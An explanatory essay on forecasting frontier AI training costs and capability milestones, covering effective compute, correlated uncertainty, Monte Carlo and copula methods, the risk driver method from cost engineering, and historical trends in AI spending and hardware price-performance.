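# Forecasting AI training cost and capability milestones when the drivers and their risks are correlated

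## What is being forecast and which drivers it depends on

Developers train a modern AI system by running a program that adjusts billions of numerical parameters until the system performs well on a large body of data. Researchers measure the computation this takes in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. Frontier systems are those trained with the most computation for their time. Forecasters try to predict what a frontier system will cost to train in a given future year and when AI will reach a defined level of capability, called a milestone.

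Forecasts of training cost and capability milestones depend on the same four drivers: spending, hardware, algorithms and data. There is at least some evidence on each driver alone, but it is harder to estimate how they move together. A chip shortage makes computation more expensive, and it may also delay the experiments researchers use to improve algorithms. An investment slump cuts training budgets and perhaps the construction of chip factories.

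### Three things called training cost

People use "training cost" for at least three different sums of money. The smallest is the cost of the final training run, which produces the released model, and even that depends on the accounting method. In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimated that the final run of OpenAI's GPT-4 cost $40 million. They counted electricity and the value the hardware lost during the run, assuming that chips lose value as better ones appear and are worth about 72% of their price after a year. They estimated that buying the hardware outright cost about $800 million. When they priced frontier runs at cloud rental rates, the costs were about twice as high on average as with the depreciation method. The relevant figure depends on the question. For a company raising money for a new cluster of chips, it is the full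 purchase price, regardless of how much is later assigned to one model.

Developing a model costs more than its final training run because it also includes failed attempts, small experiments, evaluation, fine-tuning and salaries. Cottier and colleagues assumed that development takes 1.2 to 4 times the compute of the final run. For the four models they costed in full, research staff (equity included) made up 29% to 49% of the total. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares the estimated cost of final runs with what three companies spent on research and development compute. Final runs made up 9.6% of that spending at OpenAI in 2024, and 12.3% and 22.6% at Z.ai and MiniMax, two Chinese developers whose stock-market listings disclosed the totals. These shares suggest that R&D compute spending is about 4 to 10 times the cost of final runs,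 a bigger gap than Cottier and colleagues assumed.

The two ratios measure slightly different things. Cottier and colleagues scaled up the compute behind a single model, while Denain and Wu counted a company's spending over a year, including synthetic data, basic research and unreleased models. Experiments also use chips less fully than final runs do, so each dollar spent on research buys fewer FLOP. The evidence is thin, covering only three companies with wide error bars. Still, doubling the cost of the final run probably underestimates the development budget.

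A company's total compute spending also includes inference, the running of finished models for users. Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on the AI industry, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024 and $1.8 billion on inference. It estimates that OpenAI's compute was split roughly evenly between the two in 2025. For Anthropic, Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* gives $8.95 billion for all compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, including $2.38 billion for serving customers. Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the total at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter alone, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Anthropic runs its compute as one shared pool and does not disclose how it decides the split between training, research and serving, so outsiders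 cannot work out the cost of a model from these accounts. The split also changes from year to year, so a fourfold rise in company spending does not necessarily mean a fourfold rise in the cost of a training run.

### From dollars to effective compute

The cost of a single run comes from one division:

run cost = training FLOP ÷ FLOP per dollar

A run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, at an illustrative 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar, costs $500 million. Hardware price-performance, the number of FLOP one dollar buys, depends on a chip's peak speed, the fraction of that peak which training achieves (utilisation), and the chip's hourly price. For Nvidia's H800 chip, Denain and Wu took a peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, a utilisation of 15% to 35% in the main phase of training, and a rent of $1.50 to $3 an hour. The worst combination gives about 1.8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar and the best about 8.3 × 10¹⁷. The same run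 would therefore cost from $600 million to $2.8 billion, even though the chip's peak speed is the same in both cases.

(Units need watching here. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) uses "price-performance" for FLOP per *second* per dollar of purchase price. Getting from there to FLOP per dollar means multiplying by the utilisation, which that work took as 35%, and by the chip's working life, which it took as two years.)

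Run the division backwards and a budget gives an amount of physical compute. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, add a further step, from compute to the performance of the finished model, which depends on how good the training algorithms are. Forecasters usually compress this step into a single multiplier, algorithmic efficiency, which equals 1 in some base year:

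effective compute = spending × hardware price-performance × algorithmic efficiency

If later methods need a third of the compute that base-year methods needed for the same result, algorithmic efficiency is 3. The $500 million run then has an effective compute of 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, though the chips performed 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

This product has no separate factor for data. *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (Sevilla et al., 2022) lists data, compute and the number of parameters as the three key variables in scaling laws, the empirical curves that relate a model's performance to its size and training. Pilz and colleagues assume in their equations that the developer has enough data. When data runs short, the extra compute achieves less than the product implies.

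The identity also explains how the cost of reaching a given level of performance can fall while the largest runs become more expensive. Pilz and colleagues report that training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Over the same years, frontier runs became more expensive because developers put the savings, and much more money, into bigger runs. A cost forecast therefore has to specify whether it concerns a fixed level of performance or the largest run of the year.

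Because the drivers multiply, forecasters work in logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. Suppose, for illustration, that spending grows 2.5-fold a year, price-performance 1.4-fold and algorithmic efficiency threefold. Effective compute then grows 2.5 × 1.4 × 3 = 10.5-fold a year. In orders of magnitude (factors of ten), that is 0.398 + 0.146 + 0.477 = 1.021 a year. To estimate growth in costs, forecasters subtract price-performance growth from compute growth. In its 2023 work, Epoch AI subtracted 0.12 orders of magnitude a year from 0.7 and got a figure close to the 0.51 it had fitted to the costs directly. A driver can also be the product of other factors. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario of very rapid AI progress, multiplies 2.25-fold yearly growth in the world's AI compute by 1.5-fold growth in the leading company's share to get 3.4-fold growth in that company's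 compute.

### Turning a milestone into a number

Forecasting a milestone's date also requires an estimate of how much effective compute it takes. If a milestone takes 1,000 times today's effective compute, or three orders of magnitude more, growth of 1.021 orders of magnitude a year would reach it in a little under three years. If spending stops growing while the other two drivers continue, growth falls to 0.623 orders of magnitude a year and the wait becomes almost five years. Epoch AI built an interactive model that works this way. It calculates physical FLOP from investment and price-performance, uses algorithmic progress to convert that into effective FLOP, and compares the result with an estimated requirement to give the probability, for each year, that somebody trains transformative AI (roughly, AI that changes the economy as much as the Industrial Revolution did).

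The requirement is the weakest part of a milestone forecast. Pilz and colleagues distinguish performance, a quantitative measure such as a model's error in predicting the next word of a text, from capability, the problems the model can solve in the world. Performance improves smoothly with compute, but capabilities may appear abruptly and are harder to predict, and nearly all milestones are about capabilities. Rules of thumb can also fail, as with GPT-5. OpenAI had raised training compute about 100-fold with each earlier whole-numbered GPT generation, but Epoch AI found that GPT-5 used less than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Better algorithms may have made up the difference. However, if the forecaster infers algorithmic efficiency from the results afterward, the requirement becomes very hard to refute.

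Some forecasters extrapolate a measure of capability directly instead of forecasting it from compute. One such measure, popularised by the evaluation organisation METR, is the time horizon. This is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, where length is the time a skilled human needs for the task. Evaluators time people on a set of tasks, run the model on the same tasks, fit a curve of success against task length, and read off the length at which the curve crosses, say, 50%. A 50% horizon of ten hours means that the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person ten hours, not that it works unattended for ten hours.

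Suppose the milestone is a month of a researcher's work, about 160 hours, and the horizon doubles every six months. Growing from 10 hours to 160 takes four doublings, or two years. A forecaster who thinks real use requires 80% reliability has to start from the 80% horizon, which is shorter. If it is two hours, reaching 160 takes a little over three years. The measurements don't establish which success rate the milestone requires, or whether a month of research resembles a very long test task.

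A single benchmark stops being informative once the best models get nearly everything right, and weak models score near zero on hard benchmarks. The Epoch Capabilities Index addresses this by combining many benchmarks into one scale. According to Epoch AI (2025), the scale can be used to compare frontier models with models that had 100,000 times less training compute. Its points have no natural unit, but Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) likens a gap of eight points to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. To use the index for a milestone, someone must decide which score counts as, for instance, "able to do a programmer's job", which requires judgement about the job as well as the models.

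### Ranges, correlation and events

Nobody knows these inputs exactly, so forecasters give each one a range and estimate how likely the values within it are. They usually combine the ranges using Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws a random value for every input, calculates the result, and repeats this many thousands of times. The results show which outcomes are common and which are rare.

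The draws require a decision that the ranges don't contain. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4.5 used a cluster of 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, a run of 90 to 165 days, and a price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The ends of each range are the 10th and 90th percentiles, so the true value has one chance in ten of lying below the range and one in ten of lying above it. Suppose each input follows a log-normal distribution, a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. The median cost is then about $390 million, however the inputs relate to one another. The spread is another matter:

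| How the three inputs relate | 10th percentile of cost | 90th percentile of cost |
|---|---|---|
| All rise and fall together | $130 million | $1.19 billion |
| All independent | $205 million | $750 million |
| A bigger cluster always means a shorter run; price independent | $270 million | $575 million |

These cases differ in correlation, which runs from -1, where two quantities move in exact opposition, through 0, where they have no linear relation, to 1, where they move exactly together. The bottom row is plausible because a developer aiming for a fixed amount of compute finishes sooner with more chips. The joint distribution fully describes the uncertainty by giving the probability of every combination of values. Three separate ranges are compatible with infinitely many joint distributions, and so with many different ranges for the cost.

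Denain and Wu had to make this choice in their simulation of 50,000 draws. They reasoned that rental prices and utilisation depend largely on the market or the period, so in each draw they applied one price and one utilisation rate to all the models. If they had drawn a separate price for each model, high prices for some would have offset low prices for others, and the range for a company's total would have been too narrow.

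The uncertainty discussed so far is gradual, such as a growth rate that lies somewhere between two values. A risk event, such as an export ban or a market crash, either happens or doesn't, and a forecaster describes it by its probability and its effect if it happens. Suppose a year has a 10% chance of a severe chip shortage, and effective compute grows by 0.4 orders of magnitude in a shortage year and 1.0 in an ordinary year. The average growth is 0.94 orders of magnitude, although actual growth in any year is either 0.4 or 1.0.

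Separate ranges mislead even more when one event can change two or more drivers together. For example, spending and price-performance might each have a 10% chance of not growing in any given year. Both stop growing in 1% of years if the causes are unrelated, but in 10% of years if one event causes both. At the earlier growth rates of 2.5-fold, 1.4-fold and threefold, effective compute grows only threefold instead of tenfold in a year when both stop. A shared cause makes such a year ten times as likely, though it changes neither the odds for each driver alone nor average growth. Past data may not reveal which case holds, because an event with a 10% annual chance doesn't occur at all in about one decade in three, and data from such a decade would show no sign of the dependence.

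## How cost engineers model risks that hit several items at once

Cost engineers estimate what refineries, tunnels and spacecraft will cost by adding up many items, such as steel, labour, design and testing. A single cause can raise the cost of several items at once. Engineers can model this by assigning a correlation to each pair of items, or by simulating the causes, which produces the correlations. Both approaches are well documented for construction and defence projects, and both need numbers that analysts often have to guess.

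### Why shared causes widen the total

Take n cost items that all have the same standard deviation (sd), a measure of how far a quantity typically lies from its average, and the same correlation ρ between every pair. The variance is the square of the standard deviation. The variance of the total consists of n terms for the items' own variances and n(n − 1) terms for the pairs, with each pair term scaled by ρ. Taking the square root gives

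standard deviation of the total = sd × √(n + n(n − 1)ρ)

If ten cost items each have a standard deviation of $30 million, their total has a standard deviation of about $95 million when the items are independent, $182 million when every pair has a correlation of 0.3, and $300 million when all are perfectly correlated. Correlation doesn't change the average total, but positive correlation makes high costs on some items less likely to be offset by low costs on others.

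The effect of correlation grows with the number of items, because the variance of a 100-item total includes 100 variances and 9,900 covariances. Harris, McRitchie and Smart (2023), in *One Number to Correlate Them All*, calculated that an analyst who assumes 100 items are independent, when their true correlation is 0.2, gets a standard deviation about 80% too small. Under that assumption, splitting an estimate into more items can make it look more certain without any new information. Cincotta, Goodwin and Griesbach (2025), in *Generating Full Monte Carlo S-Curves Without External Software*, considered 30 items, each with a standard deviation of 30% of its average. If the items are treated as independent, the standard deviation of the total is only 5.5% of its average. At a correlation of 0.3 it would be 17%, and adding more such items would not bring it below about 16%.

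Budgets change less than these percentages suggest, because the average cost makes up most of each one. In a 100-item example from the Australian Government's *Supplementary Guidance Note 3A* (2023), which covers road and rail projects, ignoring a correlation of 0.2 lowers the estimated 80th percentile of total cost by about 8%, and ignoring a correlation of 0.6 lowers it by about 15%. Correlation hardly affects estimates near the middle of the range.

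The same formula applies when a forecaster adds up the growth of the drivers of AI progress in orders of magnitude. With four equally uncertain drivers, the total's spread is only twice as wide under full correlation as under independence. But a ten-year forecast for four drivers contains forty yearly growth rates, and full correlation among all of them would make the spread more than six times as wide as under independence.

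### Correlation matrices and copulas

Cost engineers can build some dependence directly into a model's equations. Sander, Moergeli and Reilly (2016), in *Risk Management*, considered a delay of 5 to 20 days that costs $15,000 a day in labour and $30,000 a day in other time-related costs. When they drew a separate delay for each of these two items, the 95th percentile of the total cost was $708,000. When both items used the same delay, as they must in reality, it was $776,000. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, recommends building the model this way as far as possible. *Correlation between Cost Elements*, part of GAO's cost-estimating guide, gives the example of a training budget calculated from the cost of hardware, so that uncertainty about the hardware cost automatically carries over to the budget.

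When analysts can't write the link between items as an equation, they use a correlation matrix, a table with one row and one column per item that holds the correlation of every pair. Ten items need 45 correlations and a hundred need 4,950. Data on these correlations are scarce. GAO accepts expert judgement and says that a nominal correlation is better than none. It cites a Defense Department and NASA handbook that recommends 0.3 as the default. The *Joint Cost Schedule Risk and Uncertainty Handbook* (2013) also has 0.3 as its default, but advises analysts to try measuring the correlation first.

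Cost engineers also use other default correlations, and the choice matters. For the ten items above, 0.2 gives a standard deviation of $159 million and 0.6 gives $240 million. Harris and colleagues explain that an older recommendation of 0.2 came from a graph of the error from assuming independence, which rises steeply until the correlation reaches about 0.2 and then flattens. They prefer 0.6, which minimises the average error when an analyst has no evidence about the true correlation. They argue for using one number throughout because schedules slip in at least 80% of projects, and a slip raises the cost of every item. That is a decent reason to expect all the correlations to be positive, but not to expect them to be equal.

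Guessed correlation matrices can also be impossible. Suppose an expert puts the correlation between items A and B at 0.9, between A and C at 0.9, and between B and C at 0.2. Each number is possible alone, but if B and C both have a correlation of 0.9 with A, their correlation with each other must be at least 0.62. At 0.2, if we scale the items so that each has a variance of 1, the combination B + C − 1.8A would have a variance of −0.84, and variance can't be negative. Mathematicians call a matrix without such contradictions positive semi-definite. Some spreadsheet add-ins repair an inconsistent matrix automatically, but Harris and colleagues warn that the repaired values may differ a good deal from what the analyst intended.

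To sample two quantities from a consistent correlation matrix, the computer draws two independent values, Z₁ and Z₂, from a standard normal distribution (the bell curve with average 0 and standard deviation 1). It keeps Z₁ and replaces Z₂ with ρZ₁ + √(1 − ρ²)Z₂, which is still standard normal and has correlation ρ with Z₁. For more quantities, Cholesky decomposition finds the weights to put on the independent draws. In an example by Cincotta and colleagues, the correlations are 0.5 between the first and second quantities, 0.3 between the first and third, and 0.4 between the second and third, so the third value becomes 0.3Z₁ + 0.289Z₂ + 0.909Z₃.

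Costs rarely follow a bell curve, however, and this is where copulas come in. Any uncertain quantity can be restated as a percentile of its own distribution. A copula is the joint distribution of these percentiles. It describes which percentiles tend to occur together and contains nothing about the ranges themselves, so an analyst can settle each item's range first and the dependence afterwards. Cincotta and colleagues use a method called NORTA, short for "normal to anything". The computer draws correlated normal values, converts each into its percentile, and reads off the cost at that percentile of the item's own distribution. A normal draw of 1.28, for instance, is the 90th percentile, so the item takes its 90th-percentile cost. (High draws still go with high draws after the conversion, but for skewed costs the correlation coefficient itself shifts somewhat.)

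This approach can work well where data on many similar projects exist. *Monte Carlo Technique with Correlated Random Variables* (1992) tested correlated sampling on a large set of real construction costs and found that it predicted the variance of total cost with good accuracy. That result supports the sampling method, but not correlation matrices that experts fill in by guesswork.

### The risk driver method

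David Hulett, a project-risk consultant, promotes an alternative that he calls the risk driver method. (A "risk driver" in his sense is a cause of uncertainty, such as a supplier shortage, and not one of the four drivers of AI progress.) The thought behind it is older. The Australian Government cites a World Bank paper of 1970 for the advice to separate a project's sources of uncertainty rather than its physical parts. The procedure, as described by Hulett, in *Use of the Risk Driver Method in Monte Carlo Simulation*, goes like this:

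1. The analyst lists the main risks, starting from the project's risk register (its running list of known threats) and adding risks that come up in interviews. Even very large projects need perhaps 20 to 40.
2. The analyst gives each risk a probability and an impact. The impact is a range of multiples of the planned cost or duration, for instance a low of 0.95, a most likely value of 1.05 and a high of 1.15.
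3. The analyst assigns each risk to all the items it would affect. An item can have several risks.
4. A computer simulates the project thousands of times. In each run it decides at random which risks occur, draws one factor for each of those, and multiplies every item assigned to a risk by that risk's factor.

Some uncertainties, such as labour productivity, are bound to have some effect. They get a probability of 100%, and only their factor varies.

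*Project Cost Risk Analysis* (Hulett, Hornbacher and Whitehead, 2008) applied the method to a simplified refinery with a base estimate of $7.77 billion and ten risks. One risk was a shortage of bidders, with a probability of 40% and factors from 0.95 to 1.50. The simulation gave the base estimate a 9.3% chance of being enough and put the 80th percentile at $9.53 billion. Removing the bidder risk lowered that figure by $420 million, more than removing any other single risk did. Ranges for individual items can't show how much the bidder shortage adds to the total, because its effect is spread across several of them.

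A risk that affects many items can matter more than a severe one that affects few. In Hulett's schedule for an imaginary spacecraft, an aggressive testing schedule was certain to have an effect and most likely lengthened the activities involved by 20%. Trouble with congressional funding had a 70% probability and most likely lengthened activities by only 5%, but it applied to nearly all of them. It accounted for 135 of the 359 reserve days the project needed for 80% confidence, while the testing schedule accounted for 49.

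### How a shared event creates correlation

If one risk and nothing else affects two items, their correlation in the simulation is 1. In Hulett's illustration, adding two more risks that each affect only one of the items cuts it to 0.37. Nobody enters the 0.37. It follows from the probabilities and the impacts, and a smaller model makes the arithmetic visible. Let the cost of item i, as a multiple of its planned cost, be

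Xᵢ = 1 + 0.5Z + noiseᵢ

Here Z is 1 if a shared event occurs, with probability 0.2, and 0 otherwise. Each item has its own independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.2.

A yes-or-no variable with probability p has a variance of p(1 − p), here 0.16. Multiplying the variable by 0.5 multiplies its variance by 0.25, so the event contributes 0.04. The noise contributes another 0.2² = 0.04, so each item has a variance of 0.08. Two items have only the event in common, so their covariance (the variation they share) is 0.04. Their correlation is the covariance divided by the product of their standard deviations, or 0.04 ÷ 0.08 = 0.5.

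An analyst could enter 0.5 in a correlation matrix and get the right standard deviation for the total, but might still get the wrong shape for its distribution. Suppose there are ten such items, each planned at $100 million, with bell-shaped noise. The total averages $1.1 billion with a standard deviation of $210 million. It almost always lies near $1.0 billion (no event) or near $1.5 billion (event), and falls between $1.2 billion and $1.35 billion about once in 400 cases. A bell curve with the same average and standard deviation would put it there one time in five. Raising a budget from $1.2 billion to $1.35 billion therefore barely reduces the chance of an overrun.

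The correlation coefficient also understates the damage a rare event can do. If the event's probability falls from 20% to 5%, the correlation drops from 0.5 to 0.23, even though the event would do just as much damage if it happened.

GAO recommends the method because, as the derivation suggests, assigning one risk to several items makes them correlated, so analysts don't have to estimate a coefficient for each pair. GAO's *Cost Risk Analysis with Risk Drivers* uses the example of a drone programme whose risks include a 15% chance that a changing economy affects hiring. In that example, the method produced a wider spread than separate ranges for the items did. GAO also allows analysts to combine the two, using ranges for bias in the estimate and risk drivers for identifiable events, but warns against counting a risk twice. This would happen if, say, analysts added a hiring shortage as a risk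 driver when an expert had already widened the range for labour costs to allow for it.

The Australian Government has a stronger preference and wants project sponsors to use a method closely related to Hulett's wherever practical. It describes estimating partial correlations as "all but impossible to do reliably". For correlations that remain, it suggests running the model once with no correlation and once with full correlation. In its example, the two runs differ by $124 million at the 90th percentile. If the gap is small enough to ignore, estimators don't need to agree on a coefficient.

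### Omitted risks and guessed probabilities

A simulation includes only the shared causes that the analyst lists. If the analyst in the ten-item example forgets the event, the average falls from $1.1 billion to $1.0 billion and the standard deviation from $210 million to $63 million. The result looks more precise, and nothing in it shows the omission. Organisations leave out a great deal in practice. GAO's *Collecting Risk and Uncertainty Data* reports that the Census Bureau's first risk analysis for the 2020 census covered $4.6 billion of a $12.5 billion estimate. The Bureau then added 10% to the remaining costs for 2018 to 2020, but officials could not justify that figure.

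The easiest risks to omit are what cost engineers call systemic risks, which belong to the organisation rather than to one project. Examples are poor planning, inexperienced managers and a habit of optimistic estimating. The trade magazine Chemical Engineering reports that 10% of large projects overrun their budgets by more than 70%, whereas Hulett's illustrative refinery had a 10% chance of exceeding its base estimate by more than 30%. One hypothetical refinery is weak evidence, but the comparison shows how a plausible list of ten risks can produce a range that is far too narrow.

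Hulett and Whitehead (2016) argue that a simulation can include systemic risks alongside project-specific ones. *Integrated Cost and Schedule Risk Analysis and Contingency Determination* (2022), from AACE International, a professional body for cost engineers, combines simulation with a statistical model of systemic cost growth. I think the second approach is better because such a model can draw on the outcomes of finished projects and doesn't require anyone to name every cause of cost growth.

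The probabilities and impacts are often guesses too. According to GAO, studies have found that experts identify at best 70% of the possible range. GAO corrects for this by treating an expert's minimum and maximum as the 15th and 85th percentiles and extending the distribution beyond them. Hulett and colleagues similarly widen a stated range of 0.95–1.15 to 0.87–1.23. These corrections apply to the impacts and don't correct the probabilities. Hulett and Nosbisch (2012), in *Integrated Cost and Schedule using Monte Carlo Simulation of a CPM Model*, observe that people often underestimate the chance of a failed test because they don't like to think about failure. They recommend confidential interviews, but concede that the conclusions may be misleading without good data on the particular project.

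Experts can arguably estimate the likelihood of a supplier shortage more easily than the correlation between pipe and vessel costs, because they can compare it with past shortages. But researchers have done little to test whether the resulting estimates are more accurate. RAND's *Evaluating Uncertainty in Cost Estimates* calls for a systematic set of case studies to check expert judgements against outcomes.

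Some indirect evidence comes from NASA, which sets budgets using a joint confidence level, the simulated probability of meeting both the cost and the schedule target. Prince (2018), in *Programmatic Risk Analysis and the JCL*, reports that a group of missions came in 2.7% below their committed costs on average, and takes this as a sign that the process may be working. Some missed by much more in each direction, with the CYGNSS satellites 41% under and the SAGE III instrument 26% over. The average also can't show whether the simulations modeled correlation correctly, because correlation doesn't change the average.

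### Triggered risks and joint extremes

In its basic form, the method treats risks as independent. Hulett and colleagues advise merging related risks into one, which works when they are the same risk under two names but less well when one risk triggers another. Sander and colleagues model such chains with event trees, which assign a probability to every branch. In their example, a tunnel-boring machine has a 12.5% chance of getting buried in a fault zone. Two further branches, with probabilities of 50% and 20%, lead to the worst case, a bypass tunnel, which therefore has a probability of 1.25%. They also point out that a risk can occur more than once. If a tunnel section averages three cave-ins, a Poisson distribution (the standard distribution for counts of random events) gives a 5% chance of none and a 35% chance of more than three, which a single yes-or-no risk cannot represent.

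Hulett and Nosbisch note that simulation software can also correlate the occurrence of different risks. But this reintroduces the correlation coefficients that the method was meant to avoid, now between the risks themselves. They also acknowledge that the simulation assumes the current plan continues, whereas managers change their plans when something goes wrong.

Tail dependence is the tendency of extreme values to occur together, and it can differ between pairs of items that have the same correlation coefficient. The table compares three ways of giving two items a correlation of 0.5. According to Harris and colleagues, the commercial cost-estimating package SEER uses the last one to handle partial correlation. It uses the same percentile for every item in a set share of the runs and a separate percentile for each item in the rest.

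| Source of the 0.5 correlation | Chance that B is in its worst tenth if A is | Chance that B is in its worst hundredth if A is |
|---|---|---|
| Normal copula, as in NORTA | 32% | 13% |
| The shared event with independent noise | 46% | 5% |
| Identical percentiles in half of all runs | 55% | 50% |

If the costs were independent, the chances would be 10% and 1%. The shared event makes moderately bad outcomes coincide more often than the normal copula does, but extremely bad ones less often, because the event's effect is fixed and only independent noise can push a cost higher. Hulett's method draws one severity for all the affected items, so extreme outcomes coincide more often than in this small model. Analysts can also choose a copula with stronger tail dependence, such as Student's t. Choosing between these models from data would take hundreds of comparable projects, since only one in a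 hundred lands in the worst hundredth.

### Use in AI forecasting

No published AI forecast appears to apply the risk driver method to spending, hardware, algorithms and data together. Denain and Wu follow the same principle for two uncertain inputs, using shared draws of rental price and utilisation. However, their simulation estimated past costs and did not include events that might or might not happen.

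To use this method for AI forecasts, modellers would have to apply an event's impact to the drivers' growth rates, because the drivers multiply, and give the event a starting date and a duration. An event may also push drivers in opposite directions. An investment slump cuts spending, but it could leave chips idle and make them cheaper to rent, which would raise FLOP per dollar. The Australian Government notes that in construction a common cause rarely raises one cost while lowering another, and the default of 0.3 relies on that experience. The correlation between AI spending and hardware price-performance could be positive or negative, depending on which event occurs.

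## What the historical data show about spending, hardware and algorithms

Forecasters can learn very little from past data about the correlation between AI spending and hardware price-performance, because AI companies publish little about their costs and the main cost series goes back only about ten years. That is long enough to estimate how fast each has grown. Estimates of how fast algorithms have improved vary enormously.

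### Measuring the growth of training costs

The main study of training costs is still by Cottier and colleagues. They started with 276 models published between October 2015 and the end of 2023, and kept the 41 that were among the ten most compute-intensive when they came out. The cost of the final training run grew 2.4-fold a year from 2016, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9. The first version of the study, *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024), covered up to 45 models and found the same growth rate.

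Pricing the same runs at cloud rental rates gives almost the same growth, 2.5-fold a year. The 2.4-fold figure relies on amortisation, which charges a run only for the value its hardware loses:

run cost ≈ value per chip at the start × chip-years used × 0.32 + energy

The 0.32 is the yearly rate at which a chip loses value. It follows from an estimate that hardware price-performance improves by 0.14 orders of magnitude, or 38%, a year. A chip that costs $50,000, including its share of the server and network, is worth about $36,000 a year later, and a 90-day run starting then uses up about $2,900 of that.

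The assumed depreciation rate has little effect on the estimated growth in training costs. When Cottier and colleagues lowered it to 0.10 orders of magnitude a year, estimated costs fell by 15% on average, and when they raised it to 0.18, costs rose by 10%, but the growth rate did not change significantly in either case. Faster depreciation makes a chip worth less at the start of a run but uses up more of that value during the run, so the two effects partly cancel.

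Missing hardware prices have a larger effect on the estimated growth rate. Google trains its models on its own chips, called TPUs, which have no purchase price because Google didn't sell them during the study period. For the TPU v4, Cottier and colleagues made a low estimate of $2,203 from manufacturing costs and a high estimate of $12,119 from the prices of comparable graphics processing units (GPUs), the type of chip Nvidia sells. They used the geometric mean, about $5,200. When they left out the models with estimated TPU costs, 22 models remained and cost growth rose from 2.4-fold to 3.0-fold a year, with an interval of 2.4 to 3.7. Over ten years, that difference in growth rates compounds to a factor of nine.

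In Epoch AI's table of training costs, Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra used more than twice as much compute as GPT-4 but cost $30 million to train, compared with $40 million for GPT-4. Some of this gap is probably real, since Google doesn't pay Nvidia's profit margin, but some may come from the guessed price of Google's chips.

On average, chips made up 44% of the amortised cost of the final training runs, other server components 29%, networking 17% and energy 9%. Across the four models with estimates of full development cost, hardware made up 47% to 64% of that cost, energy 2% to 6%, and research staff the rest.

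Cost estimates for single models are rough. According to Cottier and colleagues, an amortised cost could be wrong by a factor of three or four if the developer used GPUs, and by a factor of five if it used TPUs. As a check, the cost of OPT-175B calculated from Meta's training log is $1.98 million, compared with $1.5 million by the rental method and $0.7 million by amortisation. Errors of this size matter less for the growth rate, provided they are similar in early and late years.

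The method Cottier and colleagues used to estimate training costs ties the cost series to other drivers. The price-performance trend sets the depreciation rate. Where developers hadn't disclosed chip-hours, the study could estimate them by dividing training compute by the speed the chips achieved, so overestimating a model's compute also means overestimating its cost. Correlating these costs with compute or hardware will therefore partly recover the study's own assumptions.

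### Training runs and company spending since 2023

Epoch AI has extended the cost table to July 2025, when xAI released Grok 4, and still gives overall growth as 2.4-fold a year. It estimates that Grok 4 cost $500 million and used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Costs grew faster for the largest language models. Between GPT-3 in May 2020 ($2 million and 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP) and Grok 4, cost rose about 2.9-fold a year and compute 4.2-fold. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) gives even higher rates: 3.5-fold a year for training costs, and fivefold (90% interval 4 to 6) for the training compute of frontier language models since 2020. Part of the difference arises because the 2.4-fold trend begins in 2016 and includes image and game-playing systems.

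Some of the growth in compute came from longer training runs, which didn't require more hardware. Epoch AI broke the growth down into chip speed, which grew 1.41-fold a year, the number of chips (1.69-fold) and the length of the run (1.53-fold). Chip-hours therefore grew about 2.6-fold a year. A company that uses the same cluster for longer has a higher amortised cost but doesn't need to buy more chips. Runs can't keep lengthening at this rate for long, since a 100-day run would grow to almost a year within three years.

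The cost table has no entries for GPT-4.5 or GPT-5, but these models show why a single "training cost" series can mislead. GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, so its final run probably cost less too. A series tracking OpenAI's newest flagship would therefore fall in 2025, while one tracking its largest run so far would stay flat and one tracking its total compute spending would rise steeply. The correlation between "spending" and any other driver depends on which series a forecaster uses.

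Company spending is growing faster than the 2.4-fold trend in run costs. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that compute spending is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026. That is about seven times the $6.8 billion it spent on R&D compute and inference in 2024, which works out to 2.7-fold growth a year. Epoch AI estimated Anthropic's 2025 expenses at $9.7 billion, including $4.1 billion for training compute and $2.7 billion for inference.

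Anthropic's and OpenAI's spending figures are not fully comparable because the companies account differently for sales of their models through cloud providers such as Amazon and Microsoft. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* explains that Anthropic counts all the revenue from these sales and pays for the compute, whereas OpenAI, before 2026, counted only 20% of the revenue and did not pay for the compute. Two companies with the same number of chips in use could therefore report quite different spending.

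### Hardware price-performance

Hardware is the best-measured driver. Epoch AI used sales and price estimates for 24 chips to calculate the average performance per dollar spent on AI chips in each quarter from 2023 to 2025. It grew by a factor of 1.49 a year after inflation, with a 90% interval of 1.36 to 1.66. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) covers a longer period, from the mid-2000s to 2025. It reports that chip speed in the 16-bit number format doubled every 1.43 years and release prices doubled every 5.03 years. Together, these trends imply that performance per dollar grew by a factor of 1.41 a year. Cottier and colleagues' depreciation rate implies a factor of 1.38. These estimates agree well, considering that they cover different chips, periods and number formats.

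All of these figures use peak speed, but a chip also has to move data in and out of memory. The memory bandwidth of Nvidia's chips, the speed at which they move this data, doubled only every 3.3 to 3.4 years. After allowing for rising prices, bandwidth per dollar improved by only about 7% a year. When memory limits a computation, the useful work a dollar buys therefore grows much more slowly than the peak figures imply.

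Growth was also uneven. In Epoch AI's quarterly data, price-performance improved by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The 1.49-fold average therefore mostly reflects that switch, and a forecaster who fitted a trend in mid-2024 would have estimated a much lower growth rate.

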